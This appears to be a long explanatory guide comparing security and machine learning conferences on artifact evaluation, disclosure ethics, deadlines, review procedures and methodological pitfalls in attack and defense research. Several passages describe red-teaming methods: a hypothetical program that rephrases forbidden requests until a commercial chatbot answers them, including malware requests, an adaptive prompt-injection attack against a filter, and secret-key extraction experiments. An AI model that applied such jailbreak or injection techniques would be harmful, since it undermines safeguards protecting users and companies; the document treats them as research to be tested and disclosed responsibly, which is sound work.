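Some of the CCS rules protect authors and reviewers. Authors may not host artifacts on Google Drive or a personal website, where they could change the files unnoticed or find out who had looked at them. Reviewers may use the artifacts only to evaluate the paper. A reviewer who kept a submitted attack for other purposes could lose their place on the committee and be banned from submitting papers in the future.

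For 2027, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy strongly encourages authors to submit artifacts with their papers but does not require it, and authors may not update the artifacts after the deadline. It encourages theorists to submit their proofs in the same way. NDSS invites authors to submit artifacts for evaluation shortly after it accepts their papers. This is also voluntary, and authors whose artifacts pass add a two-page appendix describing them.

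### What an artifact committee checks

All four security conferences run artifact evaluation, in which a committee separate from the paper's reviewers examines the artifacts of accepted papers. The committee awards badges, and IEEE S&P defines three:

- *Available:* anyone can download the artifact from a permanent public archive. A GitHub page alone does not count, since its owner can delete it.
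- *Functional:* the artifact has adequate documentation, includes the key components that the paper describes, and runs on somebody else's computer.
- *Reproduced:* the committee can run the experiments and get results close enough to support the paper's main claims.

USENIX made the availability check compulsory, and its committee also compares the published files with the ones reviewers saw. The other two checks are optional at USENIX, and the whole evaluation is optional at CCS and the IEEE symposium.

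"Close enough" matters because few experiments in machine learning give exactly the same number twice. For lengthy experiments, the IEEE committee also accepts a scaled-down version if the authors explain why it is still meaningful. Suppose a paper reports a robust accuracy of 62% on 10,000 images and the committee has time for only 500. The standard error from the choice of images is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times0.38}{500}}\approx 2.2\%.$$

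A run like this would easily reveal a defense whose code really gives 30%, but it would not be precise enough to distinguish 62% from 60%. On a leaderboard, that difference might be the entire claimed improvement.

### A reproducible result can still be wrong

A committee that reproduces a robust accuracy of 62% has confirmed that the defense classifies 62% of the images correctly under the authors' own attack. The committee has not tried a better attack, so the defense that rounds color values could earn all three badges even though a simple adaptive attack defeats it. Rerunning code with a bug like Sabre's also gives the same results, because the same faulty line runs on every computer.

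The IEEE definition of the Reproduced badge refers to the paper's "main claims", which slightly overstates what the badge shows. The main claim of a defense paper is usually that the defense resists attackers. Rerunning the paper's experiments can support that claim only if they were a fair test of it. The program committee is responsible for judging that, and it has already accepted the paper by the time the artifact committee starts work.

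For a defense, the badge for making code available may be the most useful of the three, even though it sounds like the weakest. Anyone with working code can skip rebuilding the defense, which took up most of Athalye and colleagues' time. They may then break it within a month, and although that would embarrass its designers, it would be very useful to everyone else. Artifacts would help more if it were easy to replace the included attack with another, but none of the three badges requires that.

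Companies keep updating their commercial language models, so if the authors' attack prompts fail, the committee cannot tell whether the prompts ever worked.

### Checklists and statements at the machine learning conferences

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR have no comparable committee for their main tracks, and rely more on what authors report about their own work. NeurIPS has the most elaborate system, a checklist of 16 questions. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify the answer in a sentence or two. NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist, shows the answers to reviewers, and publishes them with the paper.

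The NeurIPS checklist has one question on whether the paper discloses everything another team would need to reproduce its main results, and a separate one on whether the authors provide their code and data. NeurIPS warns that reviewers will not look kindly on a "no" to the first, but a "no" to the second is acceptable. Reviewers cannot reject a paper simply for missing code unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. A description clear enough for somebody to rebuild the method can satisfy NeurIPS, whereas USENIX and CCS want the files or a reason for their absence.

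In other ways the NeurIPS checklist goes further than the open science rules at the security conferences. Authors have to say whether they report error bars, how they calculated them, and how much computing power each experiment took. NeurIPS also asks whether the whole project used more computing power than the reported experiments, because of failed attempts left out of the paper. Somebody who tries twenty attacks on a defense and reports only the three weakest would have to lie to hide this, not just forget to mention it. But no item on the checklist covers how strong an attack was or whether it was adaptive, so authors can answer every question honestly and still have tested their defense badly.

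In 2024 NeurIPS tested a language model that checked authors' checklist answers against their papers. According to *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024), authors volunteered 234 papers, over 70% of survey respondents found the tool useful, and 70% said they would revise their paper or their answers. These authors were probably more conscientious than most, and stated intentions are weaker evidence than actual revisions. Still, if many careful authors found something to correct, other papers' checklists presumably contain mistakes too.

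ICML encourages authors to submit code and says it will consider reproducibility and "easy availability of code" in its decisions, which is a slightly stronger incentive than at NeurIPS. ICML's review form lists inadequate reproducibility as one reason for a score of 2 out of 6. Two years earlier, ICML explicitly accepted "no because the code is proprietary" as an answer.

If ICML accepts a paper, it publishes the supplementary material that the authors originally submitted, including any attack they uploaded for the reviewers. USENIX lets authors show reviewers an attack and keep it private afterwards.

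ICLR strongly encourages, but does not require, a paragraph on reproducibility, which does not count towards the page limit. For 2027, ICLR suggests that the paragraph point to material such as anonymous source code, complete proofs or a full account of how the authors processed their data.

### How often can other people reproduce the results?

The main study of machine learning papers at security conferences is *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, which Daniel Olszewski and co-authors published at CCS in 2023. They examined what nearly 750 papers from the leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022 and their artifacts provided, and tried to get the code to work.

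There was no statistically significant difference in the availability of artifacts before and after the conferences introduced evaluation committees. In three years of results, however, evaluated artifacts worked more often than others. The committees could plausibly have improved them, since members write to authors about things that fail to run. But evaluation was voluntary, and people with tidy, working code had more reason to volunteer, so the committees may have mostly recognized artifacts that were already good.

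The study ended before USENIX made sharing the default. If voluntary evaluation did little to improve availability, that supports the compulsory check USENIX introduced afterwards. Repeating the study on papers from 2025 and 2026 would show whether the check improved availability. It would also be interesting to know how many authors now submit a reason for not sharing instead of an artifact.

Studies of machine learning conferences have measured different things. Joelle Pineau and co-authors reported that about three quarters of accepted papers at NeurIPS 2019 came with code, up from about half the year before. The conference, which ran a reproducibility programme that year, had encouraged authors to share code but had not required it. In 2019, Edward Raff reported that he had tried to reimplement 255 machine learning papers without using their authors' code and had succeeded with 63.5%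 of them. MIDL's *Reproducibility guidelines* give a much lower figure, 22%, which the organisers of this smaller medical imaging conference attribute to researchers at Umeå University in Sweden.

Nobody can rank the two communities from these figures. Pineau and co-authors counted papers with code, which might not run. Raff tested whether a paper's text was enough for an experienced programmer, and a paper can pass that test without any code. Medical imaging has its own difficulties, such as confidential patient data. Olszewski and co-authors come closest to measuring what readers of attack and defense papers need to know, but did not include NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. The best comparison would apply their method to adversarial papers from all seven conferences in the same years.

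More evidence on reproducibility should come soon from machine learning. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* makes an existing reproducibility challenge an official track in 2026. Authors must first get their study accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and the track welcomes successful and failed replications equally. Hugging Face's *Instructions & Tutorial for Authors* describes a public challenge in which people use AI agents to reproduce ICML 2026 papers and publish a log of each attempt. If the agents are reliable enough, such challenges could cover far more papers than any team could by hand.

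Replications of security papers may be harder to publish. The NeurIPS track is for claims from leading machine learning conferences and journals, so a failed replication of a defense from USENIX or CCS seems to be outside its scope, and USENIX no longer takes replication papers.

### Telling the people at risk

An attack paper that explains a weakness well enough for other researchers also explains it to criminals, a problem most research does not have. The usual remedy in computer security is responsible disclosure, which means privately reporting the weakness to the company or group responsible for the system and giving it time to fix the weakness before publication.

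IEEE S&P strongly recommends that authors disclose vulnerabilities to affected vendors before they submit a paper. Authors who cannot do this must explain why, describe their plans, and disclose by the rebuttal deadline. The chairs allow longer delays only in exceptional cases. The symposium no longer accepts papers on condition that authors fix something later, so reviewers can treat a missing disclosure as a reason to reject.

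For 2026, USENIX expected researchers to report a weakness to those responsible as soon as they discovered it, unless they had convincing reasons for another timetable. Its reasons were that a fix can take a long time and that an attacker may independently find the same weakness before the researchers disclose it.

Both conferences also consider harm done by the research itself. USENIX's 2026 guidelines ask authors to list everyone the work might affect, including the research team, and to explain why it was right to go ahead. Approval from a university ethics board is not enough, because such boards often know little about computer security. Nor is it enough that an earlier paper used the same procedure. For 2027, USENIX no longer requires a written ethics appendix, but it strongly encourages one, and reviewers still judge the ethics of every paper. CCS requires one only when the work might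 raise ethical concerns, for example by analyzing real-world weaknesses.

Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules* describes a framework by researchers at Purdue and Carnegie Mellon that matches common research methods to the groups each is most likely to affect. The framework may help authors who would otherwise think only of the company they attacked.

At the IEEE symposium, reviewers can flag a paper for a research ethics committee, a group of program committee members that may suggest that the chairs reject it. Reviewers at NeurIPS and ICML can also flag papers, but the ethics reviewers there can only comment on a paper, not reject it. In extreme cases, the program chairs of those two conferences can reject a paper on ethical grounds, however good the science is.

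The machine learning conferences say less about disclosure. NeurIPS tells authors in its code of ethics to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures when they expose a security vulnerability. It sets no deadline, and the advice does not help much if the owner has no procedure for that kind of weakness. In its checklist, NeurIPS also asks about harmful uses of the work and about safeguards for releasing risky models or data. It does not expect wild speculation about harms. A paper that presents a better image generator should mention fake photographs, but a paper on a general method for training networks faster need not.

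ICML requires an impact statement in every paper and provides a standard one that authors may copy, which says that the work may have many consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This wording is reasonable for a paper on optimisation theory but would look odd in one on stealing private data from a model. In *Research Ethics*, ICML expects authors to identify and discuss any direct risks of their methods. ICLR's ethics statement is optional.

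### An attack on a commercial chatbot

Suppose a team writes a program that rephrases forbidden requests until a company's chatbot answers them. The program succeeds on 80 of 100 test requests, including some for working malware. To publish this work, the team has to reconcile the rules on openness with the rules on harm.

Under USENIX's guidelines, a team planning to send thousands of hostile messages to a company's live chatbot should first consider what they would cost the company and whether they could affect other users. The tests probably break the company's terms of service, which USENIX does not rule out but expects the team to have thought through. Somebody also has to read the chatbot's answers, and even the most junior member of the team should be free to refuse.

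After a team finds a weakness in a company's model, it tells the company. If the company fixes the weakness, its users are safer, but an artifact committee that reruns the experiment will see it fail. The team should therefore keep dated records of every prompt and answer. The committee can use these to check the scoring, though it has to trust that the records are genuine. If the team also ran the attack on a model that anyone can download, the committee could try to reproduce that result, because that model will not change.

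A company may also never find a fix. It can usually correct an ordinary programming error, but a chatbot's tendency to answer cleverly worded requests may have no single cause to remove. If the attack also works on chatbots from four other companies, the team has to tell all of them, and publication isn't safe until the slowest has fixed the problem. CCS prefers attacks that generalise across models, so attacks that make better papers there are often more dangerous to release.

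The team then has to decide who gets what. One reasonable division is:

| Artifact | Reviewers | Public, before a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring program and harmless test requests | Yes | Yes |
| Attack program, set up for a downloadable model | Yes | Only if it does not transfer easily to the chatbot |
| Prompts that worked on the chatbot | Yes | No, or with details removed |
| The chatbot's harmful answers | Enough to check the scoring | No |

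This would fit the rules at USENIX and CCS if the reviewers accepted the reasons for withholding the rest. CCS suggests redacted artifacts for such cases. USENIX's 2026 artifact rules also let authors place sensitive files in a permanent archive and approve each request for access, so other researchers could still get them. At the IEEE symposium, the team could have the attack evaluated and delay its release, but the artifact committee will not evaluate anything its authors never intend to publish.

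At NeurIPS the team could decline to release the code and explain why. The checklist's reproducibility item would be harder to satisfy, because a competent criminal could rebuild the program from the same description a competent researcher would need. At ICML the team would have to leave the dangerous files out of its supplementary material, because ICML would publish them if it accepted the paper. Reviewers might then mark the paper down for the missing files.

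Withholding attacks also makes defenses harder to test. If the strongest attacks stay private, people who design defenses will keep testing against weak ones and reporting good results. USENIX lets attacks stay secret until defenses are in use but sets no date for reconsidering that secrecy, so a team could honestly promise to release its attack program after a fix and still be waiting for one years later.

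## How do deadlines, revisions and decisions differ?

Each of the four security conferences has two review cycles a year and each of the three machine learning conferences has one, so authors of a paper on attacks or defenses have eleven deadlines a year to choose from. These are most of the ones that matter for 2026 and early 2027:

| Papers due | Conference | Registration due | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
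| November 13, 2025 | IEEE S&P 2026, second cycle | November 6 | March 9, 2026 |
| January 14, 2026 | CCS 2026, first cycle | January 7 | April 9 |
| January 28 | ICML 2026 | | April 30 |
| February 5 | USENIX Security 2026, second cycle | January 29 | May 14 |
| April 29 | CCS 2026, second cycle | April 22 | July 17 |
| May 6 | NDSS 2027, first cycle | | July 29 |
| August 19 | NDSS 2027, second cycle | | November 4 |
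| August 25 | USENIX Security 2027, first cycle | August 18 | December 3 |
| January 26, 2027 | USENIX Security 2027, second cycle | January 19 | May 6, 2027 |

NeurIPS takes papers in early May and decides in late September. ICLR usually takes them in late September and decides in January. One submission cycle for IEEE S&P 2026 closed on June 5, 2025, according to the conference's call for papers.

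Security and machine learning conferences take about equally long to reach a decision. ICML took 92 days in 2026, and the security cycles in the table take between 77 and 116 days. But the security conferences reject the weakest papers after five to ten weeks, and their authors can then submit them elsewhere.

### From one deadline to twelve and back to two

Until about 2017, the leading security conferences each had one deadline a year. If a team finished its work a week late, it had to wait a year or choose another conference. If reviewers liked a paper but wanted one more experiment, they had to accept it without the experiment or reject it, and a rejected paper went to new reviewers who might want something else.

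The IEEE symposium tried to fix this by moving to monthly deadlines for 2018. Authors could submit when they were ready, and reviewers could ask for a revision and then check it themselves, much as journal reviewers do. USENIX Security adopted four deadlines a year for 2020 and later cut them to three. CCS and NDSS went from one deadline a year to two.

Monthly deadlines are hard on reviewers because new papers arrive before they have finished the old ones, and revised papers return from earlier months. A small monthly batch also gives a committee fewer papers to compare each one with. The IEEE symposium first reduced its deadlines to three a year, and both it and USENIX Security had two for 2025. The organisers' reasons for reducing the deadlines are less well documented than their reasons for starting year-round review, but the growth in submissions must have made a year-round process harder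 to staff.

### A second deadline is not a second chance

USENIX, ACM CCS and NDSS do not let authors resubmit a paper to the second cycle if the committee rejected it in the first. IEEE S&P makes authors wait a year from the date they first submitted a rejected paper before resubmitting it. The second deadline therefore helps only teams that weren't ready for the first.

The IEEE symposium treats two submissions as the same paper if they have the same or similar authors, their intellectual contributions are very similar, and a reviewer could summarise both in much the same way. A complete rewrite with the same contribution counts as a resubmission. Authors who break the resubmission rule face penalties lasting more than a year. CCS and the IEEE symposium make exceptions for some papers that they rejected on administrative grounds without review.

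At USENIX, how long authors must wait to resubmit a rejected paper depends on the cycle. Authors with a paper rejected from either the August 2025 or the February 2026 cycle could not resubmit it until August 25, 2026, so those in the February cycle had little more than half as long to wait.

If ICML rejects a defense paper on April 30, 2026, the team is too late to submit it to CCS, which required the title, abstract and track by April 22 and the paper by April 29. The team could have met these deadlines only by withdrawing from ICML first, perhaps after a discouraging discussion with the reviewers, which ended on April 7.

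The nearest security deadline is NDSS's, on May 6, six days after the rejection, and NDSS lists no earlier registration date. Among machine learning conferences, NeurIPS closes at about the same time, with abstracts due slightly before papers. Six days is enough to correct mistakes and clarify the writing, but hardly enough to design a new attack and test the defense against it.

A team that wants more time could try the IEEE symposium in June, if its first cycle falls at about the same time as the year before. The symposium does not let authors register a paper that is still under review elsewhere, even if the other conference will announce its decision before the paper deadline, but ICML announces its decisions early enough to allow registration. USENIX then takes registrations until August 18 and papers until August 25, and ICLR follows in the autumn.

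If the team chooses NDSS, an early rejection on June 18 leaves it two months before USENIX registration closes, while a rejection on July 29 leaves it less than three weeks. In either case, it cannot use NDSS's August deadline. If USENIX then rejects the paper on December 3, the team's next options are ICML or CCS in January, a year after it first submitted the paper.

Withdrawal rules also affect how soon a team can submit a paper elsewhere. ICLR authors who receive poor reviews can withdraw and resubmit to another venue, and thousands do. At NDSS and the IEEE symposium, authors cannot withdraw once they have seen their reviews, and at ACM CCS they cannot withdraw at any point between submission and the final decision. A team with bad reviews in a security conference's second round therefore has to wait for the formal rejection.

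### What can a committee decide?

NDSS has kept the widest range of decisions: accept, minor revision, major revision and reject. A major revision may involve new experiments, software or proofs. Reviewers give the authors a list of "revision tasks", and NDSS accepts the paper if the authors complete them satisfactorily. Authors have three weeks in the first cycle and four in the second, and get only one attempt.

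Papers sent back for revision are usually accepted. NDSS accepted 87.3% of its major revisions and every minor one, according to *NDSS'25 Statistics* (Okhravi and Pöpper, 2025). The fixed list of required changes probably helps, because reviewers can't raise new objections when the paper returns.

USENIX dropped major revisions for 2026. Its committee can now accept a paper, reject it, or accept it subject to shepherding. In shepherding, a committee member checks small changes, such as clearer text or an explicit discussion of limitations. Reviewers should choose shepherding only if the changes are very unlikely to make them less enthusiastic about the paper. Shepherding took at most two weeks in 2026, and the 2027 calendar allows twelve days.

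At ACM CCS, a paper can get a minor revision, which may include "minor experiments" or proofs of minor lemmas. The authors explain their changes in a separate note, and the committee then accepts or rejects the revised paper. The whole process takes seven to eight weeks, longer than the five to six weeks for a major revision at NDSS, so the labels reflect how much reviewers want changed more than how long the revision takes.

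IEEE S&P has only two decisions, accept and reject. The committee judges the submitted version, plus anything reviewers explicitly requested during the rebuttal. If a paper is accepted, its authors may add a reply of under 500 words to the published meta-review. They may also address some or all of the committee's concerns in the final version, and a shepherd then removes the resolved concerns from the meta-review.

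The organisers introduced this system partly to limit the changes that reviewers ask for. Because the committee has already accepted the paper, its authors can decide which criticisms are worth addressing, and readers see the ones that remain. The risk is that a committee accepts a paper with a serious gap and leaves readers to notice it in an appendix.

The machine learning conferences essentially either accept or reject a paper. They have no equivalent of the NDSS major revision, in which the same reviewers have to approve new experiments after the first decision, so authors have to change reviewers' minds during the discussion.

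### Rebuttals and discussions

Authors have three or four days for a rebuttal at CCS and about a week at USENIX. For the first cycle of 2027, NDSS planned three days for the rebuttal and a week for exchanging messages with reviewers.

The IEEE symposium has become stricter about what a rebuttal may contain. In 2026, every paper in the second round got an interactive rebuttal, and authors could discuss new results if these helped answer open questions. For 2027, the committee decides which papers get an interactive rebuttal. Rebuttals for the other papers may not include new material. Even in an interactive rebuttal, authors may add only what reviewers asked for. If they add anything else, the symposium rejects the paper immediately.

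ICML gave authors and reviewers from March 24 to April 7 to exchange three rounds of messages. It asked reviewers to pose around three to five numbered questions and explain how possible answers would change their evaluation. Reviewers had to acknowledge the authors' response by April 3 and write a final justification saying whether it had addressed their main concerns. The IEEE symposium's 2026 call, by contrast, warned authors that some reviewers might choose not to take part in the interactive rebuttal.

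A long discussion works only if people can speak freely. Midway through the discussion period for ICLR (2026), someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. Reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion followed. The flaw had existed since the discussion began, so the organisers reset every score to its pre-rebuttal value, froze the discussion and assigned new area chairs. They asked the new chairs to estimate what would probably have happened if the discussion had continued normally.

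The organisers later found that reviewers' opinions were related to acceptance much as in earlier years. This is reassuring about the overall results, but it doesn't show that individual decisions were right. If a team had run a new attack on its defense and persuaded a sceptical reviewer to raise the score, the increase was erased, and the decision depended on whether the new area chair also found the exchange convincing.

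Because ICLR's reviews are public, anyone can see years later that a reviewer asked for a stronger attack, what the authors answered and whether the reviewer believed them. At most security conferences, readers see only the final paper, which may not mention the request.

### Submissions and reviewers

The machine learning conferences are about ten times the size of the security conferences and accept a larger share of papers:

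| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDSS 2025 | 1,311 | 211 | 16.1% |
| USENIX Security 2025 | 2,385 | about 400 | about 17% |
| NeurIPS 2025, main track | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |

The acceptance rates are not directly comparable, because organisers count submissions differently. NDSS leaves out 58 papers that it rejected without review, whereas ICLR includes 779 such papers. Without these papers, the rates are 16.1% for NDSS and 28.6% for ICLR. ICLR's total also includes 5,042 papers that authors withdrew. ICLR accepted 38.9% of the papers that got a decision, but this overstates authors' chances, since people who expect a rejection are more likely to withdraw.

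None of these rates is specific to papers on attacks and defenses. Okhravi and Pöpper report that the security of machine learning was the largest topic among both accepted and rejected papers at NDSS in 2025. The subject is clearly not marginal there, though NDSS may turn away papers that belong mainly to machine learning.

NDSS had received 694 submissions for 2024, so the total nearly doubled in a year. In the later year, NDSS accepted 20.3% of the 365 papers submitted in the first cycle and 14.5% of the 946 submitted in the second. This difference doesn't establish that submitting early improves a paper's chances, because authors who are ready months before the later deadline may simply have better papers. For 2026, 113 of the 265 papers that NDSS accepted came from the first cycle.

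All four security conferences limit how many papers one person may submit. The IEEE symposium and NDSS allow six per cycle, and USENIX and CCS allow seven. If someone exceeds the limit, the IEEE symposium rejects all of that person's papers in the cycle, while USENIX keeps the seven with the lowest submission numbers. USENIX warned in its 2026 call that authors could lose a paper because a co-author had exceeded the limit. These limits are not very restrictive, since one researcher could still be an author on 52 submissions a year to the four conferences. The machine learning conferences have also relied on requiring many authors to review, which increases the number of reviewers along with the number of papers.

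Growth has also left IEEE S&P without room for longer talks in its programme, so each accepted paper now gets a talk of roughly five to seven minutes and a poster.

Security conferences give each reviewer many more papers than machine learning conferences do. The 167 members of the NDSS committee wrote 3,629 reviews in 2025, or about 22 each over two cycles. At ICLR, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. A security reviewer can therefore compare a submission with many more papers, but has less time for each. NDSS papers got 2.8 reviews on average and ICLR papers 3.9, mainly because NDSS gives few reviews to papers that it rejects early. The workload sometimes delays decisions. CCS postponed its early rejections in the second 2026 cycle twice, from June 3 to June 10 and then to June 12, but left the rebuttal period at the end of the month.

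ICLR has to supervise 18,000 people, and its organisers could not read every review. They ran two programs that detect machine-written text and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely machine-written. They did not discard these reviews automatically, because detectors make mistakes and a reviewer may use a language model to express a sound judgment. The organisers also searched submissions for references to works that do not exist, and rejected a suspect paper only after at least three people had checked it.

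### How much depends on luck?

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a decision depends on which reviewers a paper gets. In 2014 its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. They obtained both decisions for 166 papers:

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 22 |
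| First committee rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Most of the papers they agreed on were ones they both rejected. The second committee rejected half of the 44 papers that the first accepted.

The decisions were still much better than chance. If each committee had picked 26% of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on about

$$2\times0.26\times0.74\approx 38\%.$$

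Cortes and Lawrence later found that, among the accepted 2014 papers, reviewers' scores did not predict how often a paper was cited. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying the best ones.

Alina Beygelzimer and the other program chairs repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and again about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if NeurIPS had rerun the process with different reviewers. Submissions had grown more than fivefold since the first experiment, but decisions had not become noticeably more arbitrary.

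No one seems to have published a similar experiment for the four security conferences, and the result is hard to guess. Beygelzimer and her co-authors found that a more selective NeurIPS would probably make more arbitrary decisions, and the security conferences are more selective. But security committees are smaller, their members read more papers each, and they discuss papers a lot. The NDSS committee wrote 9,576 comments in 2025, about seven per paper. An experiment with 150 papers would resolve much of the uncertainty and would take perhaps 400 extra reviews.

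Chance also gives authors a reason to resubmit papers without improving them. Suppose a borderline paper has a 30% chance with any committee, and that the committees decide independently. If its authors try four conferences, the chance that at least one accepts it is

$$1-0.7^4\approx 76\%.$$

This helps explain the resubmission bans. Without one, a team could submit the same paper to the same conference twice in a year and require a second set of reviews. But each ban covers only one conference, so the team can still submit to the other six. Reviewers at the next conference usually can't know what the previous reviewers found wrong, unless the paper came from ICLR and its reviews are public.

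### When reviewers want another attack

Suppose a team submits a paper on a filter meant to stop prompt injection. The team tested the filter only on a fixed list of attacks, which succeeded 3% of the time. The reviewers like the idea but want the filter tested against an adaptive attack, in which a program rewrites the malicious text after each failure.

If the program makes up to 100 attempts at each of AgentDojo's 629 security test cases and every attempt takes 20 seconds, the full test could take

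$$629\times100\times20\text{ seconds}\approx 14.6\text{ days}.$$

Running ten attempts at once reduces this to a day and a half. The team also has to write the attack, check that it works on an undefended assistant, and probably run it again after finding a mistake. A week is possible but tight. The conferences offer these opportunities:

| Conference | When can the team add the attack? | Time available |
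|---|---|---|
| NDSS | In a major revision | Three to four weeks |
| CCS | In a minor revision, if the committee considers the experiment minor | Seven to eight weeks, including the committee's check |
| USENIX Security | Shepherding is not meant for this | None after the decision |
| IEEE S&P | In an interactive rebuttal, if reviewers ask for it | Five to seven days for the written rebuttal in 2026 |
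| ICML | In the discussion | About two weeks |
| ICLR | In the discussion | About three weeks |

NDSS has the most suitable procedure, because the reviewers can make the attack a formal task and then check it, but much depends on how they word the task. If they ask the authors to "evaluate an adaptive attack", the authors could complete the task by honestly reporting that the attack succeeds 70% of the time, even though the defense no longer does what the paper claimed. If they ask the authors to show that the defense survives, the authors lose their publication if their own attack works. A better task would specify what the attacker knows, how many attempts it gets, which checks must show that the attack works properly, and how the authors must change their claims if the defense fails.

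At CCS, the committee would have to decide whether the experiment is minor. Writing the code may take only a few days, but the result could overturn the paper's main claim, so a strict committee would probably reject the paper. At USENIX, the same risk rules out shepherding, since a successful attack would certainly reduce the reviewers' enthusiasm. Unless the rebuttal satisfies them, the reviewers have to reject the paper or accept it without the test. If they reject it in the first cycle, the authors must submit the improved version elsewhere or wait for the next year's symposium.

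Under the IEEE symposium's 2027 rules, a team that notices during the rebuttal that its paper left out an attack cannot report the result of running it unless a reviewer asked for that test. The committee could still accept the paper and name the missing test in the meta-review. If the team then ran the attack and broke its own defense, it would have less reason to hide the failure than a team whose acceptance depended on the result, because its paper would already be accepted.

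At ICML the team can post its result and reviewers can question it, which makes a careless attack easier to expose. A reviewer might notice that the program stopped after five attempts and ask for a hundred. But the team can reply only once more, and no shepherd checks that the result appears in the final paper. ICLR normally lets authors upload a revised paper during the discussion, so reviewers can see how the new result changes the claims.

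## Do papers at security conferences meet the standards their reviewers set?

Papers at security conferences often fall short of their reviewers' standards, according to researchers who have checked published papers against a list of criteria. Most of these researchers work in security and studied their own conferences, so their counts are good evidence of what security reviewers let through, but not of whether machine learning reviewers would have let through more.

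### Attack and defense papers from 2019 to 2021

Apruzzese and colleagues, who studied how spammers and phishers behave, also analysed every paper on attacking or defending models that the four security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of the 88 papers, 72% focused on attacks. Only 24 dealt with defenses, about two per conference per year, which is too few for percentages of the defense papers alone to mean much.

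Security researchers have criticised work on altered images for years, but 63% of these papers used image data in their experiments. Only 5%, or about four papers, used data on malware, phishing or network intrusion. Most (80%) used benchmark data, and 20% included experiments on a real system. About half (51%) released their source code. More than a quarter (27%) contained no mention of costs to the attacker or the defender, even though a single passing remark would presumably have counted.

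The 2026 rules on practicality and open code came after these papers, so it would be unfair to hold the papers to them. The counts fit better with what reviewers said at the time, since few of the reviewers Soneji and colleagues interviewed mentioned practicality.

Apruzzese and colleagues also stress that each paper is sound on its own, including those that study image classifiers. They object that the papers together leave most of the systems that criminals attack almost unstudied.

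Some papers in the sample did cover much more of the system than the model. One describes an attack on the step that shrinks a picture before it reaches the model, so that the shrunken picture shows something else. The attack succeeds even though the model labels the new picture correctly. In another, the attackers made real cars stop for a "phantom" human figure with no depth. The cars' software worked as intended, because its designers had programmed it to be careful around anything shaped like a person.

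Authors described the attacker less carefully. They often wrote that the attacker had "access" to a model without saying whether the attacker could read it, change it or only send it inputs. Most also said only that the attacker receives "a probability" from the model, which could mean one number for the top answer or a number for every possible answer. An attacker can do much more with a number for every answer.

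### Machine learning as a security tool

The best-known list of errors comes from *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020). Six reviewers checked 30 papers from the previous ten years of leading security conferences for ten common errors, and the team asked the papers' authors for feedback. Every paper had at least three of the errors.

These 30 papers use machine learning for security jobs, such as spotting malware or finding bugs in programs. Several of the errors have little to do with attacks on models. One is data snooping, where a model learns from information it would not have in practice. This happens when a malware detector is trained on this year's programs and tested on last year's, because a detector in real use would not have data from the following year. Another is spurious correlation. If most of the attacks in a dataset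 come from one region of the network, the detector may learn to recognise the region instead of the attacks.

Two of the ten errors apply directly to attack and defense papers: an unsuitable threat model, and testing only in the laboratory. The errors concerning performance measures also matter for any defense that works as a detector, such as a filter for prompt injection. Suppose a filter catches 95% of malicious web pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one page in a thousand is malicious, the share of its alarms that are correct is

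$$\frac{0.001\times0.95}{0.001\times0.95+0.999\times0.01}\approx 9\%.$$

A paper that tested the filter on equal numbers of malicious and harmless pages would report about 99% instead. Both figures are correct, but a company needs the first to predict that its users will soon learn to ignore the warnings.

As recently as 2026, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* recommended reading the list before designing an experiment, and treated attacks on the model itself as a further concern with its own methods.

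### Papers on language models

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) is a similar study of security research that relies on language models. It covers all 72 such papers from the four security conferences and four software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers from a group of fifteen read each paper separately and then compared notes, and a larger group settled the remaining disagreements. Three people worked on both this study and the earlier list, so the two are not entirely independent views of what counts as an error.

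They looked for nine pitfalls and found at least one in every paper. Authors had discussed only 15.7% of the problems. The six most relevant pitfalls are below, counting papers where the reviewers thought a pitfall likely or found it in only part of the work:

| Pitfall | Papers, out of 72 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear which model was used | 62 | The paper says "GPT-4", a name that several versions share |
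| Test data may have been in the training data | 47 | A model "finds" a bug that it has already read about |
| Claims about models nobody tested | 34 | An attack works on a small model, and the authors conclude that large ones are vulnerable |
| Input cut short | 24 | The vulnerable line of a program falls outside what the model can read |
| One fixed or vague prompt | 23 | A model looks safe because the prompt suited another model |
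| Unchecked labels from a language model | 15 | A model decides which jailbreaks succeeded, and nobody checks |

The finding that every paper has a pitfall is less serious than it sounds. It results mostly from failures to identify the model, and in 27 of the 47 cases of possible leakage, the reviewers had no direct evidence of leakage. Companies rarely publish their training data, so even careful authors often can't rule it out.

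Of the 72 papers, 38 were about the security or safety of language models themselves. On average, about 1.8 of the nine pitfalls were clearly present in these papers, compared with 2.1 in papers that used language models to detect vulnerabilities and 2.5 in papers that used them for repairs. Attack and defense papers were therefore fairly typical. Leakage and cut-off input mostly distort results when the model is a tool, while unclear model versions and untested claims are more serious when the model is the target.

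Evertz and colleagues showed that attack success rates can vary widely between versions of the same model. They gave models a secret key to protect and tried to extract it with 16 kinds of attack, in about a thousand attempts per model. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and 16.1% of the time on the January 2024 version. If a team tested the January version without its defense and the November version with it, a defense that did nothing would appear to reduce successful attacks by 71%.

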